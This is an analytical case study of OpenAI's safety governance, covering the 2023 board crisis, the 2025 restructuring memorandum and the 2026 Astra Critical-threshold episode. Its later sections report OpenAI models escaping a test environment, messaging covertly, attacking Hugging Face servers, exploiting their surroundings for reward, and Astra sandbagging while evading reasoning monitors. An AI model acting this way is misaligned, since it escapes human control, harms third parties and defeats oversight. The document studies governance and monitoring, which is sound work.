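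On Tuesday, November 21, the board agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors, the technology executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers.

Signing carried little risk, especially once most colleagues had signed, so the directors had to guess how many people would leave. Employees' financial interests made the threat more credible. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from employees, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead if the company fell apart. Microsoft might still have paid employees for their shares. While it was discussing the hires, OpenAI's chief operating officer estimated in a text to Altman and Nadella that this would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's shares included. At that price, an employee could have moved to Microsoft without losing much.

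Not everyone who signed was defending Altman's record. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety.

### What the directors did not know

The directors' distrust went back at least to the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner learned of the launch from screenshots on Twitter, as Robertson, Lopatto and Field report in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. Shivon Zilis, a director at the time and a close associate of Musk, testified that the entire board had objected strongly to the lack of notice.

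Several later complaints concerned the deployment safety board, an internal body that reviewed models before release. In her deposition, which Heath quotes, McCauley agreed that six incidents had contributed to the dismissal.

| What the directors held against Altman | What it concerned |
|---|---|
| He did not tell the board before ChatGPT's release | A release |
| He told them that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4 | A release |
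| He did not disclose a test of GPT-4 in India that had skipped a joint safety review | A release |
| He claimed that OpenAI's lawyers had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from safety review | A release |
| He delayed the appointment of an AI safety expert to the board | Board membership |
| He falsely reported that McCauley wanted Toner to leave the board | Board membership |

None of the six was about whether to train a model.

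The most detailed evidence concerns GPT-4 Turbo. Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department saw no need for a review. Peters reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* that she then asked Jason Kwon, OpenAI's senior lawyer at the time. His account did not match Altman's, so she sent the model to the safety board as a precaution. Musk's lawyers nevertheless asked Schizer to assume that Altman had released the model without a review. Sutskever, who had reported the incident to the directors, admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether the review had taken place.

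If Murati is right, the review procedure had some effect, because the model went through it after the chief executive had said it did not have to. But she was a senior executive acting on her own caution, and there is no sign that the review changed or delayed the model. The reviews were also fairly rough. Toner described the safety board's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

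The directors had also tried to improve the board's expertise by considering four AI safety researchers for membership: Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. Toner testified that Altman generally proposed people from commercial start-ups instead and contributed significantly to a deadlock. In April 2023 Altman suggested that D'Angelo should leave because of a conflict of interest. Toner suspected that the real reason was D'Angelo's closer supervision of the company. After questions from other guests at a dinner, D'Angelo also prompted the exchange in which the board learned that Altman owned OpenAI's start-up fund. Altman had been serving as a supposedly independent director with no financial interest in the company.

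The board learned about a product from Twitter and about its chief executive's finances from dinner guests, so it had little of the information it needed to exercise real authority. Altman gave a different account, testifying that the directors offered him almost no justification beyond the claim that he had not been forthcoming (Quartz, 2026). Murati, whose complaints had helped to persuade the directors, described her criticism as "completely management related".

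### A breakdown of trust

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, expressed full confidence in Altman and returned him to the board. WilmerHale found that the old board had dismissed Altman because it no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about "product safety or security, the pace of development", the company's finances or what it told investors and customers. It also found that the directors had been entitled to dismiss him, but that his conduct had not required it.

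This summary warrants caution. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) notes that OpenAI did not publish the report itself. The company also had an interest in closing the matter. McCauley doubted that Taylor could be impartial, because Altman had previously proposed him as a director and the two had long known each other. Zilis objected that the public never learned what had really happened. Sutskever, however, knew of no reason to question the independence of Taylor or Summers.

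However, the former directors' testimony largely agrees with WilmerHale on the central point. Toner described a pattern of behaviour that raised doubts about Altman's honesty, and did not identify a single act that led to the dismissal. Neither she nor McCauley described an attempt to stop a model. No scaling decision was at issue, so the case cannot show what happens when a safety board refuses to let a lab scale a model.

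Safety was still relevant to the dismissal. Four of the six incidents concerned what Altman had told the directors about releases and reviews, and a board that cannot believe its chief executive on those subjects cannot judge whether a model is safe. The directors made a similar argument in their Sunday statement, writing that his lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. McCauley testified that this worried her because the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. The directors were therefore trying to protect their ability to make safety decisions later, but the attempt led to them losing it.

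### Who held real authority

Caputo treats the episode as a failure of the nonprofit board model. The best argument for this view is that the employees and Microsoft defeated the directors by threatening to move the lab elsewhere, and they could have made the same threat if the board had refused to train a model. This argument holds regardless of why the directors acted.

Microsoft could offer salaries, computing power and a licence to most of OpenAI's technology. If the staff had left, the nonprofit would have kept legal control of a nearly empty company, while the same people built the next models for an employer without a nonprofit board above it. Even if Toner was right that the mission could justify letting OpenAI collapse, the collapse would probably have delayed scaling only for as long as it took to set up the new laboratory. Microsoft's power was also limited, since neither it nor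 the board could keep OpenAI going without the staff. Zilis recalled Nadella describing Microsoft's position as "below them, above them, around them", and her reading of this as complete control overstates that power.

A refusal to train a model might still have gone better than the dismissal. If the directors had ordered a six-week halt to one training run because a test had found a specific danger, Altman would have kept his job, the share sale could have gone ahead, and the directors would have had a test result to show the staff. Employees who had joined because of the mission might have supported the directors. An open-ended halt would have been harder to defend, because it would have threatened the value of everyone's shares more directly than a new chief executive who kept training models. The crisis is therefore stronger evidence that a board cannot impose a long pause than that it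 cannot impose a short one.

The directors did have some bargaining power. D'Angelo kept his seat, and Altman did not regain his until more than three months later, after an investigation. But Campbell testified that the new board's members lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. Any later director who considers dismissing a chief executive will also know that this attempt failed.

### What the board might have done differently

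The directors could have checked their evidence. Sutskever had sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", with screenshots that came mostly or entirely from Murati. Sutskever did not speak to Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo. He also repeated a story that Murati had heard from another executive about Altman's departure from his previous job, at the start-up investor Y Combinator, but did not ask that executive about it. The memo named several people whom the board might want to interview, but Sutskever did not recall discussing such interviews with the other directors. He later called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. WilmerHale also criticised the directors for acting without a full inquiry, without warning important partners and without giving Altman a chance to respond.

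The directors had a reason for secrecy. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he expected Altman to "find a way to make them disappear", meaning the discussions about removing him. But an outside law firm could have interviewed witnesses confidentially before the vote, giving the directors findings to publish on the first day. Instead, they explained the dismissal in one vague sentence, which left employees to guess at the reason.

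The directors also needed allies inside the company, above all Murati. Toner testified that Murati would not serve as interim chief executive unless the board made its decision look legitimate, and that Murati did not see that her own support would have done much to legitimize it. "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow," Toner said, "and she didn't realize that she was the wind." The directors seem to have relied on Murati without first getting her to commit publicly. Sutskever had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way.

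The board could have taken the less drastic step of strengthening itself first. The four directors who removed Altman could presumably also have broken the deadlock over new directors. If they had added a safety expert to the board and required in writing that the safety board report directly to the directors, they would have depended less on Altman's word. He would have noticed the shift in power and might have resisted it, but he would have found it harder to rally 750 people against a new director than against his own dismissal.

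Better preparation would probably have reduced the revolt. Employees complained about the process in their letter, and Murati testified that the board had not followed a process people could trust. It is much less certain that better preparation would have kept Altman out, because the share sale and Microsoft's offer would have been just as attractive to employees after a careful inquiry. The board's best chance was probably to use its majority to obtain more information and keep dismissal as a later option.

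### The five questions

1. **Was the rule written beforehand?** The directors' power to dismiss Altman was, but OpenAI had not yet published a safety framework that said when to stop a model. In 2015 Altman had proposed a safety board as a "second key" for dangerous releases, and bylaws that would require the board's consent to them, according to emails in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*. Seven years later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT without telling its directors.
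2. **Who could say no?** A majority of the six directors could. Their power over training was part of their general control of the company, and they relied on managers to tell them when to use it.
3. **Did they?** They dismissed the chief executive but did not refuse a model.
4. **What did it cost?** Three of the four directors who voted for the dismissal lost their seats, and OpenAI came close to losing its staff. No public evidence shows that a training run started later as a result.
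5. **What else could explain the outcome?** Personal distrust and a struggle over board seats explain much of it. In October 2023 Toner published an article that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic, and he at one point supported removing her from the board. A month later they voted together to dismiss Altman.

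## OpenAI's safety committee and the 2025 restructuring

The board that took over after Altman's return set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Gulf News' *New committee will spend 90 days evaluating the safeguards* reported that OpenAI's top safety executive had resigned weeks earlier and that the company had effectively disbanded his team. The committee had 90 days to evaluate OpenAI's safeguards before reporting to the full board. Altman was a member, so he was helping to judge safeguards he was responsible for as chief executive. OpenAI had already begun training its next model when it announced the committee, so it started that run without the committee's advice.

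In September 2024 the committee recommended that it become independent, and Altman left it. The Decoder lists four members: Zico Kolter, who became chair and heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University; Adam D'Angelo, who had stayed on the board after the 2023 crisis; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Executives would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, and the committee could delay a launch over safety concerns, according to Peters.

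### A company under a foundation

OpenAI also wanted a structure that would let it raise money more easily. It first proposed to end the nonprofit's supervision of the business, which would have left the nonprofit mainly a grant-making charity. OpenAI changed the plan under pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, who supervise charities in their states. It completed the restructuring in October 2025.

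The business is now a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 per cent of it, a stake that Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, values at close to $200 billion. Other shareholders can normally outvote a 26 per cent holder, but the foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N, that lets it appoint every director. It can also remove directors, but its agreement with California describes only the power to appoint as "sole", so other shareholders may also have some right to remove directors, though not to choose their replacements.

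The coalition had opposed the first plan. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), it called the final version a substantial improvement, mainly because of the safety terms the two states had obtained.

### What OpenAI promised the states

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for a signed memorandum, which the California Department of Justice (2025) published. The memorandum's most important paragraphs for safety follow.

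| Paragraph | What OpenAI agreed to | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 7 | The foundation appoints the company's directors and must approve changes to its mission or to voting rights over directors | This lasts only while the foundation holds Class N shares, which its board may give up |
| 8 | On safety and security, the company's directors and the committee may consider only the mission, and no shareholder's financial interest | OpenAI has not explained publicly which decisions count as safety and security |
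| 9 | The committee belongs to the foundation and oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment". A contract gives it an effective right to approve the company's actions in this area | OpenAI has not published the contract |
| 10 | The committee's chair sits only on the foundation's board, may attend all the company's board meetings, and receives what its directors regularly receive | The chair has no vote there |
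| 11 | The committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds | The foundation can change the committee's authority if it notifies Bonta first |
| 13 | The company provides staff, technology and other support that the foundation reasonably needs, free of charge | The foundation has to ask for them |
| 14 | Within a year, at least one more director will sit only on the foundation's board | The rest may sit on both boards |

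Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, obtained largely the same terms, summarised in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In Delaware, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who under OpenAI's mission are all of humanity.

Paragraph 8 goes further than the law on public benefit corporations, which only requires directors to balance profit with other interests. A director who voted to release a dangerous model because the company needed the revenue would violate paragraph 8. But OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone, and a director could sincerely believe that this is more likely if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals. Paragraph 8 does not rule out that argument, which will often lead to the same decision as a commercial argument would.

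### Releases and training

The committee can clearly halt a release. Whether it can halt training depends on how one reads paragraphs 9 and 11 together.

The words "model development" support a broad reading. The committee oversees safety practices in development as well as deployment, and it has a right to approve the company's actions in that area. Starting a large training run on a model that has already behaved dangerously could well be such an action. Paragraph 11 also uses the general term "mitigation measures", which could include pausing training to reduce a risk.

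Read narrowly, the memorandum lets the committee do no more than halt a release, because it allows measures "up to and including" that step. The approval right must also be "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, and public descriptions of that practice concern launches. Robert Bartlett, a professor at Stanford Law School, expected the committee to have a "pretty active role". But alongside his assessment, Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) lists only control over safety procedures and the right to halt releases as the committee's powers.

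Suppose the committee learns that a model still in training has broken out of its test environment. It can forbid the company to release the model. It can probably also require better isolation before training resumes, because isolation is a safety practice, and this could stop the run for weeks. It would find it much harder to block a larger run only because it thinks nobody should build so capable a model yet. The memorandum does not mention such a power, and the company could argue that the decision is a matter of strategy. The contract might settle whether the committee has this power, but OpenAI has not published it, so outsiders can be sure only of the committee's power over releases.

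More drastically, the foundation's board could replace the company's directors with people who would stop the training. This would resemble Sam Altman's dismissal in 2023, and employees and investors could again threaten to leave.

### Who can enforce the promises, and for how long

Only the attorney general and the foundation, acting for itself and its subsidiaries, are parties to California's memorandum. If they disagree, the Superior Court in San Francisco decides. The memorandum gives employees and the public no right to sue, and it sets no fines. The attorney general can make the foundation pay for experts, but only to review corporate changes such as a sale of control. The memorandum doesn't allow him to inspect a model or order the committee to act. If the committee approved a model in good faith and the model turned out to be dangerous, OpenAI would probably not have broken its promise.

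The memorandum has no end date and neither side can end it alone, so it is harder to escape than a safety framework, which a company can rewrite whenever it likes. However, several changes require only notice. The foundation must tell Bonta at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a reduction in the rights of its Class N shares. It must also give advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but the memorandum does not specify how far ahead. Bonta would then have to persuade OpenAI or a court to stop the change.

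California sued OpenAI over safety in November 2026. In July, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bonta opened an investigation and served a subpoena in late September, as the California Department of Justice announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the company and the foundation as defendants and accuses them of knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. It relies on state laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, which the state could have used without any memorandum. But the suit gives the foundation's directors a reason to supervise the company more closely, because the state is trying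 to hold the foundation responsible too.

### Who sits on the boards

By autumn 2026, nine of the foundation's 11 directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year. Until September, Kolter was the only foundation director not on the company's board, so every other member of his committee was also a director of the company it oversees. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

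A director who sits on both boards knows the company's plans and can raise objections early, and the memorandum requires yearly training on the duties owed to each board. But a director who has helped approve a sales plan may find it hard to block the company's main product. Ellen Aprill, the scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than OpenAI's earlier proposals would have, but that the overlap between the boards makes it "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

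Her concern applies to some extent even to directors who sit only on the foundation's board. The foundation's grants depend largely on the value of its stake, so a long pause could leave it with less to spend on work such as curing diseases. Paragraph 8 requires the committee to ignore this in safety decisions, but outsiders can't check whether it does.

Paul Christiano became the second director to sit only on the foundation's board on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. He joined the committee and can observe the company's board but not vote. He was one of the four safety researchers OpenAI's directors had considered for the board in 2023. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend, and he later advised the US government on testing frontier models. He still holds his government post, where he will recuse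 himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

A company that wanted a quiet committee would be unlikely to choose Christiano. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) gives subjective estimates of the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI: 4 per cent in the next year and 15 per cent in the next three. He thinks the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He also asks people not to treat his arrival as an endorsement, and to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

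The OpenAI Foundation presents Christiano's appointment as evidence that its governance structure works. It says that oversight improves when directors are willing to challenge prevailing assumptions, and that the two attorneys general helped strengthen the structure. *OpenAI Report Card* describes the timing, during an uproar over the July attack, as closer to public relations. Both could be right, because a respected critic improves a company's reputation but can also damage it by resigning publicly. That threat gives Christiano some influence beyond his single vote on the committee.

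### Staff and information

Independent members can still rely on the company for information. Kolter told the jury in Musk's lawsuit that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, as Lopatto and Field reported. Those people work for the company, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help the committee supervise the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

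Under the memorandum, if the foundation asked for 20 engineers to check the company's tests and the company refused, the foundation's board would have the final say on whether it reasonably needed them. Such a staff would give the committee more real authority, but there is no public sign of such a request.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May, before the July attack, an internal team had noticed models exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know about the message exchange or understand its significance, so part-time directors probably didn't either.

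Employees could warn the committee directly, but they may fear for their jobs. In October 2026 three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed wrote to the committee and two other bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. CBS News reported in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* that OpenAI attributed the dismissals to a "breach of trust".

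### Two delays and no known refusal

When the restructuring was announced, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because nobody had seen it impose its values on the business. Kolter's sworn testimony in May 2026 is the best evidence against this claim. He said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and had delayed others many times by requesting more data before a final review. He reported no resistance from the company.

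This is more than most boards in the industry can cite, though Kolter had an obvious interest in presenting his committee as effective. He did not say which models were delayed or for how long. The delays may have come before October 2025, in which case the restructuring did not cause them. The lack of resistance could mean that managers accept the committee's authority, or that it has asked only for delays they could easily tolerate.

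No public record shows the committee refusing a release outright, or delaying, changing or stopping a training run. Its known role in the response to the July attack was to oversee the review and receive regular briefings on new security controls that were slowing research, according to OpenAI (2026). OpenAI did not mention the committee in its August description of the pause in some training, or in its September *Safety overview* (2026) for the release of GPT-6 Astra. The committee may have pressed for the pause, approved it or only heard about it.

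The lack of a public refusal is consistent with a committee that managers take seriously, because engineers who expect hard questions may fix a model before the review. It is also consistent with a committee that seldom asks about training, or doubts that it has any power over it. Suppose an outsider starts by thinking the two explanations equally likely, and expects to see no public refusal 80 per cent of the time if the committee deters managers and 95 per cent of the time if it does little. Seeing none should lower the outsider's estimate of the chance of deterrence only from 50 to 46 per cent.

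OpenAI could easily provide better evidence. It could publish how many training and release plans went to the committee, how many changed before or after the committee reviewed them, and how long each delay lasted, without including the technical details. These figures would fit naturally in the yearly report the company owes the public on its progress towards the mission.

### The five questions

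1. **Was the rule written beforehand?** The committee has had power over releases since September 2024, well before the July attack. But the memorandum does not name any danger that would oblige it to use that power.
2. **Who could say no?** The committee can refuse a release. Its authority over training is uncertain, and the foundation's board could intervene there only by replacing directors or relying on a disputed reading of the contract.
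3. **Did they?** The committee formally asked for two delays, and the company agreed. There is no known refusal of a training run.
4. **What did it cost?** Nobody outside OpenAI can tell without knowing the models and the length of the delays. A week before a minor launch would cost far less than a month while a rival was releasing its best model.
5. **What else could explain the outcome?** The engineers may have needed the extra time anyway. Managers may also have agreed because two attorneys general were watching, in which case some of the committee's influence comes from the states and could fade if their successors lose interest.

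## OpenAI's Astra model reaches the Critical threshold, 2026

Unlike the agreement with California, OpenAI's safety framework names specific dangers that require the company to act. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had crossed the framework's highest threshold for cybersecurity, Critical, which requires it to halt further development. It released Astra two days later. This is the most direct test so far of whether a written threshold can stop a company from scaling.

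### High, Critical and the instruction to halt

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the second version of a document the company first published in December 2023. It covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three abilities that could lead to such harm: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each ability has two thresholds, High and Critical.

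A High model makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended computer systems. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases such a model, and must keep the model secure during development.

A Critical model creates an unprecedented danger, so OpenAI needs safeguards during development even if it never plans to release the model. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

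OpenAI's framework gives two instructions for Critical models that do not quite match. Its table of thresholds requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The main text requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, which assumes that development continues. Under the table's wording, OpenAI could resume development once it had written a standard, even if it had not yet met it. The framework contains no Critical standard, as its detailed examples of safeguards cover only High models. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the framework's second version better organised than the first, but said it "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI had not stated how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

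OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must then announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. There is no public sign that OpenAI used this clause for Astra. Even so, rivals can influence the decision, because OpenAI also considers how much danger their models already pose when it judges whether its own safeguards are sufficient.

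According to an appendix, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from several departments, reviews the test results and advises the chief executive or his delegate, who makes the decision and may accept any remaining risk. The chief executive chooses the group's members and chair for one-year terms, and can decide without the group if it delays. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse decisions.

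Changes to the framework go through the same process. A chief executive who wanted to continue could therefore overrule the advisers, interpret the threshold generously or rewrite the framework, and only the board could stop him.

### The July breach and the warnings before it

Several OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face while looking for answers to OpenAI's test of their hacking ability. An internal research model that OpenAI had never planned to release did most of the damage. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure.

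OpenAI had several chances to stop the tests after the first warning signs in late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to the models' improvised message board but decided the test could continue. On July 5, after an outage, the security team opened an investigation, then repaired the affected service and let the tests resume. By July 8 the models were back on the internet, and on July 11 they were running commands at Hugging Face. OpenAI began stopping the tests on July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed an attack.

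OpenAI's protections were strongest around its products. It monitored models' written reasoning during many large training runs and in most of its internal coding agents, but not during these tests. OpenAI later calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

The framework has the same emphasis, requiring tests before each major deployment but covering a model still in development only if OpenAI's forecasts suggest a severe risk. It also requires safeguards against a misbehaving model when OpenAI makes large-scale internal use of a model rated High. That requirement was at issue in an earlier dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the breach, was rated High, but whether a test counts as internal use is debatable.

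OpenAI calls Astra the first model it has rated Critical, so it did not give that rating to the research model, even after that model had used previously unknown flaws to break into real companies. OpenAI may have been right, since the definition of Critical requires success against many well-defended critical systems. But an instruction to halt takes effect only after the company tests a model and concludes that it has crossed the threshold.

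OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, to investigate the breach independently. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that the company limited their investigation to events between July 7 and July 13. This excluded the warnings in May and June, which are the most relevant to how OpenAI governs itself.

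### From the first finding to the release

OpenAI disclosed its response in stages, mainly in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* and *Path to Astra* (all 2026).

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After July 19 | Stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that reach the internet, then let them resume one by one under new controls |
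| By August 4 | Began a two-week pause in RL training on its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training |
| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
| August 18 | Disclosed the two-week pause, and said that its largest planned RL run was still on hold while smaller runs and tests continued |
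| August 28 | Restarted the largest run, but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold |
| September 1 | Rated Astra Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient for release |
| September 3 | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with its most advanced hacking abilities open only to a small group of testers |

OpenAI did not publish the start date of the two-week pause. On August 18, it described the pause as finished, so the pause must have begun by August 4.

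The evidence for the Critical rating was strong but open to dispute. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that company experts asked Astra to attack widely used, well-defended software without guidance. Astra broke through a web browser's defences in 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some standard protections, so they gave Astra the official release, which it broke through after 12 more hours. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security lab, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

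OpenAI rated Astra Critical when it could have cited Irregular's result to keep the rating at High, which is some evidence that it took the threshold seriously. By September 1, however, the stricter rating placed little burden on OpenAI, because the company declared its safeguards sufficient in the same announcement.

### What caused the pause

The breach, not the Critical threshold, almost certainly caused the two-week pause. The pause began before August 7, when OpenAI first concluded that Astra might be Critical. It also covered several models, whereas the instruction to halt would have applied only to Astra. On September 1, OpenAI wrote that it had paused the training after the breach to strengthen its infrastructure.

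OpenAI also had a technical reason to stop RL in particular, independent of its framework. It found that during one training run, models had increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their normal tools failed, and had sometimes earned rewards for it. More training of the same kind could have made the problem worse.

OpenAI gave reporters a somewhat different account in August. As Forlini reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company called its new safeguards "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" and cited Astra's abilities as a second reason. Both reasons may be true, but a company looks better if people see its reaction to an accident as planned policy.

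The framework probably had more influence after August 7. OpenAI applied its strictest security rules to Astra and to models built for cybersecurity. It also began monitoring Astra whenever the model used tools, but required this for other models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol only in RL training and tests. On August 18 a significant number of Astra projects were still on hold because they did not meet the rules. The Critical threshold explains why OpenAI treated Astra more strictly than the others, which the breach alone does not, since Astra had played no part in it. However, a worried security team might have singled out the company's most capable hacking model even without the threshold.

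OpenAI's decision to hold back the largest run is harder to attribute. The run was one of several intended for future versions of Astra, so the hold delayed a more capable model and not just a launch. OpenAI cited the breach, Astra's abilities and rapid progress in its research, and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed to the decision.

Legal pressure is a weaker explanation for the two-week pause. Alabama's attorney general did not serve a subpoena until the last week of August, after the pause had ended, although OpenAI's lawyers may have expected one. There is also no sign of a government order. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

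OpenAI did not mention the two-week pause in its August 7 announcement and described it only after it had ended. This counts in the company's favour, because a company that wanted only a better reputation would have had more reason to announce the pause when it began. However, OpenAI was already under intense scrutiny by then and could expect investigators to ask later whether it had kept training.

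### Whether a partial pause was a halt

OpenAI called its slowdown "pacing", a term from the open letter that AI company employees had published in July. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some of their work but that "neither is stopping." eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* noted that most research, product work and deployment continued. Read literally, the instruction to halt further development of a Critical model would have ruled out much of what OpenAI did with Astra in August.

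The sequence of events gives OpenAI a reasonable defence. In August it only suspected that Astra was Critical, which under the framework required it to start work on safeguards. By the time it confirmed the rating, it had judged the safeguards sufficient. But if this defence is accepted, the instruction barely constrains OpenAI, because the company chooses when to confirm a rating. It can continue while saying it "cannot rule out" that a model is Critical, finish its safeguards, and then announce the rating and the remedy together. OpenAI restarted its largest run four days before it confirmed that Astra was Critical.

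A literal halt might also have left Astra more dangerous, because engineers teach a model to refuse harmful requests by training it further. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of disguised requests for hacking help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI credits new training techniques. This is a good argument for continuing safety training on a Critical model, but it does not justify a large RL run meant to build a more capable successor.

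To justify that run, OpenAI has to rely on the word "specified". It had put new safety and security requirements in place before August 28, and if those amounted to a Critical standard, the table allowed development to resume. This is a fair reading of the text, but it means the halt only requires OpenAI to write requirements before continuing.

OpenAI's actual policy was to stop work that failed its new security rules and continue work that passed. This may well be better than a complete halt, because it puts pressure on the riskiest projects and gives engineers a reason to fix them. The policy also covered internal use, which safety rules often neglect. Before staff could widely use Astra models as coding agents, the models had to pass alignment tests and a period of restricted use. Still, most readers in 2025 would not have understood "halt further development" to mean this policy.

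### Who judged the safeguards sufficient

OpenAI followed its own procedure for the release. The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leaders judged the safeguards sufficient for a public launch. All of them worked for OpenAI. The company has not said who approved restarting its largest training run, a decision that mattered more for scaling than the launch did.

Outside organizations supplied evidence but had no vote in OpenAI's decision. Four private firms tried to get around Astra's safeguards and found no method serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had limited time and could not finish testing how well monitors would work when Astra acted as an agent. It did find that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring.

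OpenAI's own tests supported that concern. When researchers told Astra to do badly on purpose and hide it, a monitor that saw only the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of cases, compared with nearly all cases for GPT-5.6 Sol. But when researchers told Astra to attack a decoy target, a monitor that could also see its actions caught every successful attack. Astra also seemed less inclined to misbehave. In simulations based on the July breach, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted such decoys in 56 per cent of tests without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did.

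Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable. The decision to release Astra was close enough that an independent judge might have asked for more time, though none of this proves that the leaders were wrong. On November 16, more than ten weeks after the release, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company.

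The advisers may also have lost some support within the company. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026) and said that research leaders for each kind of risk report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Both sides agree that separate people now handle biological and cyber risks, but they disagree about whether a single team still assesses the risks as a whole.

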